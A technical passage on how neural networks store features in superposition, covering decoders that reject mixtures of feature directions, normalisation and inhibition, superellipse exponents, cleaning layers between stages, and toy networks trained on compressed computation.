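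If feature values can vary, no decoder can always be right. A text in which the "French" and "dog" features each have value 0.71 produces the same vector as the unit-length mixture, so a network that rejects this vector as interference also misses the two weak features.

Interference as large as 0.71 is rare in our example, where it is more than six times the usual amount. The unit-length mixture is still a useful test case because it has the same length as a single feature direction, so any difference in how a network responds to the mixture and the feature must come from their directions.

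A separate unit can check for a pair directly by adding the readings of features 1 and 2 and firing if the total exceeds 3/2. The total is 2 for the plain sum, 1 for a single feature and 1.41 for the unit-length mixture, so the unit fires only for the real pair. By the formulas of Li and colleagues, checking every pair this way with the best threshold takes about 1,600 dimensions in our example, compared with about 560 for detecting the features one at a time. Detecting single features first and combining them in the next layer therefore uses fewer dimensions.

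### Bounded-distance and nearest-codeword decoding

Now let the codewords be the feature directions. The squared distance from the unit-length mixture to w_1 is 2 − 2 × 0.707 = 0.586, so the distance is 0.765, as is the distance to w_2. The mixture is therefore outside the decoding radius, which is 0.707 for perpendicular directions.

A nearest-codeword decoder accepts the mixture of w_1 and w_2 and returns whichever one a tiny error favours. A bounded-distance decoder rejects the mixture and reports a failure. Andrews and Dolinar (2012), in *Performance of the Bounded Distance Decoder on the AWGN Channel*, note that the bounded-distance decoder becomes a nearest-codeword decoder as the chosen radius grows. Their example is commands sent to spacecraft, where discarding a command is far better than delivering one that is probably wrong. A network layer usually has no separate way to report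 a failure, so rejecting a vector means giving the same output as when no feature is active.

A bounded-distance decoder for the (7,4) Hamming code never rejects a word, because every seven-bit word is within one flip of a codeword. In 1,000 real dimensions, by contrast, almost every vector is far from all the codewords. For our random codebook, which has a decoding radius of 0.64, the chance that a random unit-length vector is close enough to any of the 10,000 directions to be decoded is below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

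Bounded-distance decoding rejects equal mixtures whatever the overlap between the two directions. Let D be the distance between w_1 and w_2, and let x be any vector equally far from both. Going from w_1 to w_2 by way of x can't be shorter than going straight, so

D ≤ ‖w_1 − x‖ + ‖x − w_2‖ = 2‖x − w_1‖.

The distance from x to either direction is therefore at least D/2, which is at least the decoding radius. It equals D/2 only at the midpoint (w_1 + w_2)/2, which has length less than 1, so the unit-length mixture is always strictly outside the decoding radius of both directions.

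The margin can be very small, though. If the angle between the directions is φ, the mixture is 2 sin(φ/4) from each, and the radius, which is half the distance between the directions, is sin(φ/2). The mixture's distance is therefore 1/cos(φ/4) times the radius, which is 8% more than the radius for perpendicular directions and only 1% more for directions 30 degrees apart.

The proof also doesn't rule out a third codeword near the mixture. In the pentagon, rescaling w_1 + w_3 to unit length gives exactly w_2, so every decoder accepts the mixture. Our random codebook avoids this, as the previous section showed.

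Uneven mixtures are harder to reject. A unit-length vector is within 0.707 of w_1 whenever its reading on feature 1 is above 0.75. If the feature directions are perpendicular, a mixture of two features can meet this condition when its weaker component is up to 88% as large as the stronger one. Reducing the radius to 0.5 raises the required reading to 0.875 and lowers the 88% limit to 55%.

Mixtures of more features are easier to reject. If r perpendicular directions contribute equally to a unit-length mixture, each has a reading of 1/√r and lies at a distance of √(2 − 2/√r) from the mixture. With three features, the reading is 0.58 and the distance is 0.92. With 13, the reading falls to 0.28 and the distance rises to 1.20.

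However, the same decoder also rejects real pairs. The plain sum w_1 + w_2 is at distance 1 from both directions, further than the unit-length mixture. Peter Elias and John Wozencraft introduced list decoding in the late 1950s. *List Decoding*, lecture notes by Rudra, Guruswami and Nelson (2006), explains that a decoder can handle larger errors if it may return a list of answers, which usually contains only one. A list radius of 0.8 would return both features for the unit-length mixture, but the plain sum needs a radius of at least 1. Every feature direction is also at distance 1 from the zero vector, so a decoder with that radius would list all 10,000 features when none is active.

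If permitted sums of features are also codewords, the decoder can identify real pairs. With two on-or-off features, the codewords 0, w_1, w_2 and w_1 + w_2 are the corners of a square with sides of length 1, so the decoding radius is 0.5. But the unit-length mixture of w_1 and w_2 is 0.41 from w_1 + w_2, so bounded-distance decoding reports both features. To reject the mixture, the decoder would need a radius below 0.41.

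### Why a fixed threshold fails for longer mixtures

An equal mixture of two perpendicular feature directions, with length c, gives a reading of c/√2 for each feature, so both readings exceed a fixed activation threshold θ once c exceeds 1.41θ. For an equal mixture of r perpendicular directions, c must exceed θ√r. With θ = 0.85, the readout rejects a unit-length mixture of two directions but reports both features if the mixture is longer than 1.20.

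Raising θ doesn't help, because the minimum vector length needed to activate the ReLU rises in the same proportion for single directions and mixtures. The relative preference for single directions also shrinks as vectors get longer. With θ = 0.7, the ReLU output for feature 1 is 0.30 for w_1 and 0.007 for the unit-length mixture. If both vectors are ten times as long, the outputs are 9.3 and 6.4.

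Different readout weights can't solve the problem either. Suppose a unit fires when ⟨v, h⟩ > θ for some weight vector v. The threshold can't be negative, or the unit would fire when h is zero. Detecting w_1 therefore requires ⟨v, w_1⟩ to be positive. Rejecting w_1 + w_j however it is scaled requires ⟨v, w_1⟩ + ⟨v, w_j⟩ to be zero or less, so ⟨v, w_j⟩ must be negative. To reject the mixtures of w_1 with every other feature, all the other directions would have to lie on the same side of a flat boundary through the origin. For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the chance of this is negligible.

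A stricter threshold also makes the readout less tolerant of interference. In our example, a readout with θ = 0.85 would miss about 1.1 of the 13 active features per input. It would miss features as rarely as at the earlier best threshold of 0.59 only if the interference shrank by a factor of 2.7, which takes about 7,500 dimensions instead of 1,000. It would also usually miss any feature with a value below 0.85.

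The limit is higher for directions that overlap. If their inner product is s, the unit-length mixture reads √((1 + s)/2) on each. This is 0.77 for the closest pair in our random codebook, where s = 0.19. For two directions 30 degrees apart it is 0.97, so a threshold that rejects the mixture but still detects a single feature must fall between 0.97 and 1.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* explains why narrow margins are a problem for later layers. If a threshold separates active from inactive features by only a tiny margin, the next layer may be unable to compute the AND of two features. It can do so if every feature's reading is close to 0 or 1 on every input.

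### What normalisation and inhibition add

A threshold that works at every length needs information about the rest of h, and the simplest way to include it is to divide h by its length first. Each reading is then the cosine of the angle between h and the feature direction. For w_1, this is 1 when h points along w_1 and 0.71 when h is an equal mixture of w_1 and a perpendicular direction, regardless of the length of h. Andrews and Dolinar mention a similar decoder from communications, the bounded-angle decoder.

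But after this division, w_1 + w_2 and the unit-length mixture are the same vector. Any decoder that uses only the direction of h must give the same answer for both, so it can't reject the mixture while reporting the real pair. With 13 perpendicular features active, each has a cosine of 0.28, so a threshold of 0.85 would reject them all.

Most language models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. This prevents h as a whole from growing, but a mixture can still take up a larger share of it.

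Neuroscientists have studied a gentler form of normalisation. In divisive normalisation, as *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures* defines it, a neuron's response is divided by the summed response of a larger pool of neurons. One version for our readout is

y_i = ⟨w_i, h⟩² / (c² + ‖h‖²),

where c is a constant. As h gets longer, y_i approaches 1 for a single direction and 1/r for an equal mixture of r perpendicular ones. The network can also calculate ‖h‖² from its readings, because in a tight frame the squared readings of all n features add up to (n/d)‖h‖².

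A threshold of 1/2 on y_i rejects equal mixtures of every length, but it also rejects every real pair. A lower threshold can accept real pairs, but it also accepts long mixtures. With c = 1, for example, y_i is 0.50 for a single feature, 0.33 for the plain sum of two features and 0.25 for their unit-length mixture. A threshold of 0.3 correctly accepts the first two and rejects the third, but it accepts the mixture once its length exceeds about 1.22.

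The visual cortex shows a similar effect. A neuron that responds strongly to stripes at one angle responds less when perpendicular stripes are laid over them, even though the perpendicular stripes alone have little or no effect on it. Here the response to a mixture is only weakened, but some neurons come closer to responding as if only one stimulus were present. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* cites recordings from monkeys in which the response to several stimuli often matched the response to one of them instead of an average, as normalisation predicts.

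Features can also inhibit one another directly. For two features with readings r_1 and r_2, a simple rule is

y_1 = ReLU(r_1 − βr_2),  y_2 = ReLU(r_2 − βr_1).

With β = 1, an equal mixture of two features gives zero on both outputs whatever its length, and so does a real pair. With β = 0.5, a single feature gives 1 on its own output, a real pair (the plain sum of the two features) gives 0.5 on each output, and a unit-length mixture gives 0.35 on each. A threshold between 0.35 and 0.5 accepts the single feature and the real pair and rejects the unit-length mixture, but it also accepts mixtures that are long enough.

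Inhibition between all 10,000 features has to come after a threshold that removes small readings. About half of the inactive features in our example have small positive readings, which add up to roughly 450. Without the threshold, subtracting that total from each active feature's reading of 1 would suppress the active features completely.

If each feature instead inhibits the other through its output, the result depends on β. When β is below 1, an equal mixture settles at two equal, reduced outputs, but when β is above 1, that balance is unstable and a slight difference grows until only one feature is active. This winner-take-all behaviour resembles nearest-codeword decoding, because it turns the mixture into a single feature instead of rejecting it. A simulated network in *Synapse-type-specific competitive Hebbian learning forms functional recurrent networks* learned this kind of inhibition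 from single striped patterns. Its response to two overlaid patterns was weaker than the sum of its responses to each alone, and when one pattern had lower contrast, the other dominated the response.

The table shows how five decoders treat different vectors when w_1 and w_2 are perpendicular.

| Vector | Nearest codeword | Within 0.707 of a codeword | Reading above 0.5 | Reading above 0.85 | Cosine above 0.85 |
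|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 w_1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | 1 |
| Unit-length mixture | 1 or 2 | None | Both | None | None |
| Plain sum w_1 + w_2 | 1 or 2 | None | Both | Both | None |
| Mixture of length 2 | 1 or 2 | None | Both | Both | None |

### An exponent for the preference for single directions

We can't inspect the decoder in a large trained network directly, but we can perturb its activations and measure how much the later layers change. Small perturbations often have almost no effect. The range over which this holds is the *activation plateau*. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a perturbation v as

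R(v) = F(Σ a_i |⟨w_i, v⟩|^p),

where a_i is the network's sensitivity to feature i and F is a function that turns the total into a response. We can take F to be increasing. The exponent p determines how much a few large readings count compared with many small ones.

Suppose that the plateau ends when the response reaches a fixed level, which happens at length c_1 along w_1 and at length c_2 along w_2. For perpendicular directions, if the other features contribute nothing, a perturbation with components x and y along the two directions reaches the same level when

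(x/c_1)^p + (y/c_2)^p = 1.

This curve is a *superellipse*, and p is the superellipse exponent. When c_1 and c_2 are equal, the curve is a circle for p = 2 and approaches a square as p grows. Dividing by c_1 and c_2 removes any difference in sensitivity between the two features, so p measures only the preference for single directions over mixtures.

For an equal mixture, let the sensitivities be equal and the mixture have length c. Each component is then c/√2, and the sum is

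2a(c/√2)^p = 2^(1−p/2) · ac^p.

A single direction with length c_1 gives ac_1^p. Setting the two equal and solving for c gives

c = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · c_1.

An equal mixture of r directions therefore needs to be r^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a single direction. For two directions, that is 12% longer when p = 3, 19% longer when p = 4, and only 5% longer when p = 2.3, which is roughly the value Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured in language models.

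They also tried the method on a toy network that removes noise from 8,192 features using 1,024 neurons. Two single feature directions ended the plateau at lengths between 4.1 and 4.3, and their equal mixture ended it at 4.70. An example fit for this network gave p = 2.91, for which the formula predicts about 4.68, but this isn't an independent test because the fit itself uses mixtures of two features. Random directions, which mix thousands of features, are a harder test. They ended the plateau at a length of 5.93, about 1.4 times the length for a single feature, while the full sum with p = 2.91 and equal sensitivities predicts about 3.5 times. An exponent fitted to pairs may therefore be a poor guide to mixtures of many features.

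### Why the exponent has to be above 2

With p = 2, the sum inside F is a quadratic form:

Σ a_i ⟨w_i, v⟩² = vᵀAv, where A = Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ.

A is a d × d matrix, so it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, however many features there are. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that it can't favour more than d separate directions over all the others. It can't favour even d directions, because if the eigenvalues differ, mixtures of the most sensitive features get a stronger response than the least sensitive feature does, and if they are all equal, every direction gets the same response.

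We can see the problem with just two perpendicular directions. Write q(v) for vᵀAv. Expanding the squares gives

q((w_1 + w_2)/√2) + q((w_1 − w_2)/√2) = q(w_1) + q(w_2).

The two unit-length mixtures have the same average response as the two single directions, so the mixtures can't both get a response weaker than that average. If the codebook is a tight frame, WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the average of q over all n feature directions equals its average over random directions, whatever the sensitivities are. The network can therefore be more sensitive than average to some features only if it is less sensitive to others.

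A higher exponent removes this restriction by shrinking the contribution of small overlaps. The table gives the sum inside F for unit-length vectors in our random codebook, with all sensitivities equal to 1. For infinite p, it gives the largest reading instead. Values can be compared only within a row.

| p | Single feature direction | Equal mixture of two | Random direction | Extra length the mixture needs |
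|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 10 | None |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.21 | 0.50 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 18% |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 41% |

At p = 2, a feature's own reading contributes 1 to the total and its small overlaps with the other 9,999 features contribute 10. At p = 4, those overlaps contribute only 0.03, so all 10,000 directions can stand out in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

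The extra lengths for p = 3 and p = 4 are smaller than the formula's 12% and 19% because the formula ignores the other features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim justify ignoring them on the grounds that features in superposition are nearly perpendicular and that superellipses fit their measurements well. Each overlap is small, but at p = 2.3 the 9,999 overlaps in our example add up to about 4, compared with 1 for the feature itself. In this codebook, a fit to two directions would give an exponent of 2.3 if the exponent in the full sum were about 2.8. The fitted exponent may therefore understate the network's preference for single directions.

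As p approaches infinity, only the reading that is largest relative to its feature's limit matters. The plateau ends as soon as any one reading reaches its limit, so each feature has an independent threshold. As we found for the fixed threshold, an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has to be 1.41 times as long as a vector along one of them to end the plateau, so even an infinite exponent doesn't reject mixtures at every length. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect p to be between 2 and infinity in real networks.

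Research on associative memory found a similar role for the exponent. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), Krotov and Hopfield replaced the squared overlaps in the energy function of a Hopfield network with higher powers. With squares, many stored patterns contribute similar amounts to the energy, and the network confuses them. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) explains that with a power of 3, the number of patterns a network can store grows faster than linearly with its size. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) says that several stored patterns act together when the power is small, while the one with the largest overlap dominates when the power is large. It also warns that other networks with steep activation functions don't automatically share the robustness of these memories.

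### What the codebook and decoder need

A network needs several properties at once to detect single features and ignore mixtures of them. Properties marked "Derived" follow from the calculations above, and the others are published results.

| Part | Requirement | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | No third direction lies close to a mixture of two others | The readout would report an absent feature | Derived |
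| Codebook | Features that need separate detection have little overlap | The mixture's reading, √((1 + s)/2), approaches 1 as s does | Derived |
| Decoder | It can refuse to answer | A nearest-codeword decoder always returns something | Published, Andrews and Dolinar |
| Decoder | Its threshold is above the mixture's reading and below a single feature's | Otherwise it accepts the mixture or misses the feature | Derived |
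| Decoder | It compares each reading with the others or with the length of h | A long enough mixture passes any fixed threshold | Derived |
| Decoder | It keeps some information about the length of h | A real pair and a unit-length mixture have the same direction | Derived |
| Decoder | Its response grows faster than the square of each reading | A quadratic response can't favour more directions than dimensions | Published, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim |

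## Cleaning up interference between layers

The readouts in the previous sections read h only once. Interference of 0.11 does little harm there, because a threshold removes most of it and no later step depends on what remains. But a deep network reads and rewrites its features many times, and any error in one layer's output becomes part of the next layer's input.

### How errors compound

Suppose a layer only relabels its features, so that feature 1 becomes feature 2, feature 2 becomes feature 3, and so on. It reads each feature with an inner product and writes the result along the new direction. In our example of 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions with 13 active features, each reading has a typical error of 0.11. A linear layer writes these errors along with the signal. The active features contribute 13 to the squared length of the new vector, and the errors on all 10,000 features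 contribute another 130. Interference grows with the length of the vector, so the typical error is about 0.4 at the second reading and 1.3 at the third, which is more than the signal from a fully active feature.

A better linear readout would barely help. As we saw earlier, no linear readout can bring the typical error below 0.108, even on the first reading.

A ReLU with a threshold of 0.5 returns most inactive features to zero, but its outputs have to be doubled to bring active features back to around 1, which also doubles the errors in those features. These errors grow to about 0.23 after one layer, 0.5 after two and 1 after three. To stop this growth, a layer has to return active features to 1 as well as inactive ones to 0.

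Cleaning up each feature separately would take at least 10,000 nonlinear units, but a layer with 1,000 neurons has only 1,000. So the layer has to clean up the features by applying its nonlinearity to neurons that each respond to many of them.

### Computing the AND of two features

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* studies networks that compute logical circuits on features that are either on or off. The basic operation is AND, which must respond to a pair of features but not to either one alone, the reverse of rejecting a mixture.

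The unit from the previous section that adds two readings and fires above 3/2 responds more easily to mixtures than to vectors along a single direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, a vector along one of them must be longer than 1.5 to make the unit fire, but an equal mixture only has to be longer than about 1.06. The unit's boundary, x + y = 3/2, is a straight line, which corresponds to a superellipse exponent of 1, and rejecting mixtures requires an exponent above 2.

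A network can combine features and clean up interference in different layers. Once a layer has computed "in French and mentions a dog", that pair is a feature with its own direction, and the next layer can clean it up like any other. Cleaning also helps the AND unit, which would otherwise fire for a single feature with a value of 2 as if both features were present.

The paper's construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, which avoids using a separate neuron for every pair (about 50 million neurons for 10,000 features). Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, we average the outputs of the neurons connected to both. If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If feature 1 is active but feature 2 is not, a neuron outputs a nonzero value only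 if its subset happens to contain another active feature, which is rare when the subsets are small.

The number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log n if each input feature has its own coordinate, but it grows as √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the inputs are already in superposition. These results describe very large layers. The construction connects each feature to each neuron with probability log² n/√d, and in our example that formula gives a value above 1, which is not a valid probability.

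An untrained layer with random weights also makes these ANDs readable. Features 1 and 2 push some neurons in the same direction and others in opposite directions. The summed outputs of the first group minus those of the second average zero unless both features are active. The paper proves that the error shrinks as 1/√d. Being able to read a combination of features from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

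### Rounding each neuron

The AND layer leaves an error of about k/√d in each output, because k active features can form up to k²/2 active pairs. The construction follows it with a cleaning layer, which works in three steps:

1. Read all n features with inner products.
2. Write them in a new codebook, where each feature connects to each neuron with probability 1/√(dk) and a random weight of +1 or −1.
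3. Round each neuron's input to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

Steps 1 and 2 are linear, so one d × d matrix can do both, and the network doesn't need a separate unit for each feature. Without errors, each neuron's input would be a whole number, because it is a sum of +1s and −1s from active features. The rounding function is a staircase made from eight ReLUs. It is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so it removes any error smaller than 1/3.

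With d = 1,000 and k = 13, each feature connects to about nine neurons and each neuron to about 88 features. Rounding can fail if three or more active features push the same neuron in the same direction, because the staircase stops at 2. This happens in at least one neuron on only about one input in 20.

Interference is a bigger problem, because each neuron also collects the reading errors of its 88 features. These errors have random signs, so they add up to about √88 × 0.11, or 1.07, which is three times what the staircase can remove. The cleaning layer therefore doesn't work in our example.

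For a fixed number of active features, the reading errors shrink as 1/√d and the number of features per neuron grows as n/√d. The squared error at a neuron is then proportional to n/d^1.5, so the layer can clean at most about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the limit of 1/3 must be three times the typical error, a layer with 13 active features needs fewer dimensions than features only when it has more than about 85,000 features. Counting all eight ReLUs in each staircase raises that threshold to about 44 million features.

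Cleaning removes the errors inherited from earlier layers, which is enough to stop them from compounding. Some interference remains because active features still share some neurons in the new codebook. This leaves an error of order √(k/d), as in any newly written random code.

A network can compute a circuit with L layers of n gates each by alternating AND layers with cleaning layers. AND is enough to build the other two-input gates. For example, x OR y equals x + y − (x AND y). The network has 2L layers, each with a width of about n^(2/3)k², again ignoring logarithmic factors. Without cleaning, the errors could grow exponentially with depth. A single layer could also compute the whole circuit as a weighted sum of ANDs of up to 2^L inputs, but its width would grow exponentially with L.

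The theorem requires that at most k gates are on in each layer of the circuit, with k no larger than about d^(1/3), and it allows the network to fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. It doesn't cover features that vary in strength or are active on most inputs.

### Thresholding after every stage

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to limit how narrow such a network can be. A network can assign n ANDs to n outputs in n! orders, and an architecture that can produce every order needs different weights for each. Specifying one order takes about n log₂ n bits. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, a constant number of d × d matrices hold a number of bits proportional to d², so d must grow at least as fast as √(n log n).

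Specifying the order of 10,000 outputs takes about 118,000 bits, as much as a 122 × 122 matrix of 8-bit weights can hold. A layer with d neurons can store exponentially many features, but it can compute at most about d²/log d new ones. This limit also applies to trained networks, although a particular function with a regular pattern may need fewer bits.

The limit holds even if the network gets some outputs wrong. Adler and Shavit prove this with an error-correcting code in which each codeword is the list of one function's outputs on all inputs. They choose the functions so that any two differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. A network that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs is then still closest to the function it was meant to compute, so its weights must contain enough information to identify that function.

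Their construction comes close to the lower bound, with a width of order √n log n. It gives each AND a *channel*, a random set of neurons that receives both of the AND's input features. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so neurons in the channel output 1 when both features are active and 0 when only one is.

Imperfect readings of the inputs add a small error to each neuron, which a threshold can remove. Overlapping channels cause a larger error. Suppose the network computes "A and B" and "C and D", and the two channels share a neuron. If only A and C are active, this neuron outputs 1, just as it would if one of the ANDs were true, so no threshold on that neuron can separate the two cases.

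The network averages the neurons in each channel. Each channel has on the order of log n neurons, so one wrong neuron changes the average only slightly. The network then encodes these averages with a new random codebook, which spreads the remaining error thinly enough for a threshold to remove it.

The threshold takes two steps, y = ReLU(x − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). Values of x up to 1/4 become exactly 0, and values of 3/4 or more become exactly 1. The next stage therefore starts without any error, so the network can repeat the process any number of times.

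This version works when each feature appears in at most n^(1/4) of the ANDs, which is ten for 10,000 outputs. Above that limit, too many channels overlap, so Adler and Shavit give the frequently used features their own random codes, much like the random subsets described earlier.

| | *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* | Adler and Shavit |
|---|---|---|
| Width for n features, without logarithmic factors | n^(2/3)k² | √n |
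| Features active at once | Up to about d^(1/3) | Two, or more at a cost that grows exponentially |
| Cleaning step | Round each neuron to a whole number from −2 to 2 | Set each neuron to 0 or 1 |
| Inputs on which it may fail | A negligible fraction | None |
| Origin of the weights | Random construction | Random construction, tested on every pair of inputs |

The two widths aren't directly comparable, because the narrower network handles only two active features. Both constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. However, Adler and Shavit report that later work found similar channels in networks trained by gradient descent.

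### Two ways of counting errors

Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions the stored vector h needs for every pairwise AND to be readable when the codebook is random. They give each AND its own threshold unit, so their result covers the size of h but not the number of neurons needed.

The answer depends on the success criterion and the threshold. The criterion can require either that the average number of wrong ANDs per input approach zero or that the probability of getting every AND right approach 1. The threshold can be fixed at 3/2 or set to its best value.

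| Criterion | Threshold | Dimensions when ln k is much smaller than ln n | Full formula in our example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors approaches zero | 3/2 | 16k ln n | 2,450 |
| All outputs are almost always right | 3/2 | 8k ln n | 2,240 |
| Average number of errors approaches zero | Best | 4k ln n | 1,690 |
| All outputs are almost always right | Best | 2k ln n | 1,600 |

The constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 apply to Gaussian random directions and randomly chosen supports, in the limit where k and n/k are large but ln k is much smaller than ln n. In our example, ln k = 2.6 and ln n = 9.2, which is far from that limit, so the largest requirement is about 1.5 times the smallest instead of eight times. If ln k is nearly as large as ln n, all four requirements are about 32k ln k.

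The pairs with one active and one inactive feature show why the criteria differ. Our example has about 130,000 such pairs, but their sums all come from the same 10,000 readings. The typical interference is σ = √(k/d). The highest of the k active readings is about λ_1σ above 1, where λ_1 = √(2 ln k), and the highest of the n − k inactive readings is about λ_0σ above zero, where λ_0 = √(2 ln(n − k)).

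All these pairs are right if the highest active reading plus the highest inactive one stays below the threshold. With a threshold of 3/2, this means that σ(λ_1 + λ_0) must be below 1/2, which gives

d > 4k(λ_1 + λ_0)².

The average number of errors doesn't depend on whether pairs share readings, so we would get the same average from 130,000 independent sums. The highest of those would be about σ√2 · √(λ_1² + λ_0²) above 1, which gives

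d > 8k(λ_1² + λ_0²).

When λ_1 is small compared with λ_0, the second requirement is twice the first.

The average is higher because errors come in bursts. If one active feature has an unusually high reading, its sums with many inactive features exceed the threshold at once. Such inputs are rare, but each produces so many errors that they account for most of the average.

Li and colleagues show this in a simulation with k = 1,024 and n = k⁶⁴, using 1.5 times the number of dimensions needed for all outputs to be right. None of the 4,096 random draws had errors, yet the calculated average was 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per draw. Real networks have far fewer than 10¹⁹² features, and the gap is much smaller at ordinary sizes.

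The best threshold is above 3/2 because there are far more pairs with one active feature than with two. A pair of active features is misread if its sum is too low, and the lowest such sum is about 2λ_1σ below 2. The gap between 1 and 2 has to leave room for both kinds of error, so

d > k(3λ_1 + λ_0)².

Dividing the gap in proportion gives a threshold of about 1.59 in our example. The choice of threshold matters much more in a simulation with k = 1,024 and n = k⁴. With 1.35 times as many dimensions as this formula requires, the best threshold got every output right in 3,984 of 4,096 draws, while a threshold of 3/2 did so in two.

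For a chain of layers, getting every output right on almost every input is the more useful criterion. The network will probably fail anyway on a rare input with thousands of false ANDs, and that failure doesn't affect other inputs. But training usually minimises an average error, which gives those rare inputs more weight.

The next layer also has to store the results. Thirteen active features form 78 active pairs, out of about 50 million possible. Reading each pair from a random codebook with a threshold of 1/2 would take about 11,000 dimensions by the earlier formula, 8k ln n. A network of fixed width therefore has to keep only the ANDs it needs, which is why the circuits above limit the number of active gates in each layer.

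### A cleaning step that training finds

A small denoising network from 2026 shows what a single cleaning step looks like after training. It has 3,072 inputs, one for each feature, followed by 1,024 neurons and 3,072 outputs. Two or three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, with a little random noise added to all of them. The network has to output the same features without the noise. Because nearly all features are off, a network could get a low squared error by outputting zero everywhere, so the training loss gives more weight to active features.

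The neurons use tanh³(x), which is almost flat near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. It turns an input of 0.1 into 0.001 but an input of 1.5 into 0.74.

After training, the weights from features to neurons fell into three groups, near −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The positions of the zeros looked random, and codebooks with randomly placed zeros gave a similar loss. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* uses a similar codebook in its cleaning layer, with random connections and weights of −1, 0 and 1. The trained weights differ in that the nonzero weights into each neuron appear to share a sign, so two active features reinforce each other at a shared neuron instead of cancelling.

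When the network had more neurons than features, training gave each neuron at most one feature, and the weights took only a few exact values. With superposition, the weights fell into groups and varied around the centre of each group, because some features shared more neurons than others. The theory behind the experiment predicts a normal distribution within each group, but the two outer groups had some further structure.

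These results are preliminary. The experiment used tanh³ partly because it made the theory easier, and the weights formed less distinct groups with a more common nonlinearity and loss. The task is also easier than cleaning up interference between layers, since each feature arrives on its own input and the noise is independent of the other features. Training can find a code that removes noise in one step, but this experiment doesn't test whether a deep network learns to do so repeatedly.

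## What codebooks trained toy networks learn

The denoising network only had to copy its inputs. A network that must compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons is a harder test of the coding model, because the constructions in the previous section would give each function a codeword spread over several neurons. The first well-known candidate for such a network turned out to be doing something else.

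### A network that gained from noise in its labels

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy task called *compressed computation*. A network with 50 ReLU neurons receives 100 features, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and has to output x_i + ReLU(x_i) for each. A residual connection adds the input to the neurons' output, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs. If each neuron computed one ReLU and the network ignored the other 50 features, the average squared error per active feature would be 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all the features alike, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

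Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to the residual connection. The model stores the features as random directions in 1,000 dimensions and reads them with inner products. These directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection adds a little of every other feature to each output, and the neurons have to correct for it. The task is then equivalent to learning

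y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix of small numbers that mixes the features.

Bhagat and colleagues varied the size of M and found that more mixing lowered the loss, up to a point. Without mixing, the trained network did no better than computing half the ReLUs and ignoring the rest. When they continued training a network without the mixing it had first been trained with, its advantage disappeared immediately.

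A linear version of the task shows how noise in the labels can help. Fifty neurons can reproduce at most 50 independent directions of the matrix I + M, where I is the identity. Each direction has a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches it, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the singular values left out. Without mixing, all 100 singular values are 1, so it makes no difference which 50 the network fits. Mixing raises some and lowers others, so the network can lower its loss by fitting the 50 largest, without computing any additional ReLUs. This is consistent with the weights Bhagat and colleagues observed, which lay mostly in the space of M's top 50 eigenvectors.

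### Why the loss exponent matters

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the network only had to output ReLU(x_i). Each feature was active with probability 0.02. With squared error as the loss, the network learned 50 of the 100 features perfectly and ignored the rest. With the average fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Its fourth-power loss was about 1/28 of what a network would get by computing half the features perfectly and ignoring the others. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution.

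To see why 2 is the dividing line, suppose only one feature is active, with a positive value x. It sets the hidden neurons to x times a fixed pattern, so the outputs are x times one column of a 100 × 100 matrix T. In a perfect network, T would be the identity, but the signal passes through only 50 neurons, so T has a rank of at most 50. Any such matrix has a total squared difference from the identity of at least 50, or 1/2 per feature. Representing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the other 50 already achieves this minimum, so sharing neurons can't reduce the squared error when features are active one at a time.

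Now suppose that the network treats all features alike. Each active feature produces gx at its own output and leaks equally into the other 99. By the argument behind the Welch bound, the squares of these leaks add up to at least g²x². For x = 1, the smallest possible errors are:

- squared error: (1 − g)² + g², which is lowest at g = 1/2, where it equals 1/2;
- fourth power: (1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99, which is lowest at g = 0.82, where it is about 0.006.

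Ignoring half the features gives an average loss of 1/2 under both squared error and the fourth power. Sharing neurons therefore has no advantage under squared error, but it has a strong advantage under the fourth power, which penalises a few large errors much more than many small ones. By the same calculation, sharing is better at every exponent above 2.

The trained network shrank its outputs to about 0.81 of the correct value, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explain as a way to reduce leakage into inactive outputs. This is closer to 0.82 than expected from such a simple argument, which ignores inputs with several active features. Leakage from those features adds up, which is probably one reason the measured advantage was 28-fold rather than the 90-fold the formula gives.

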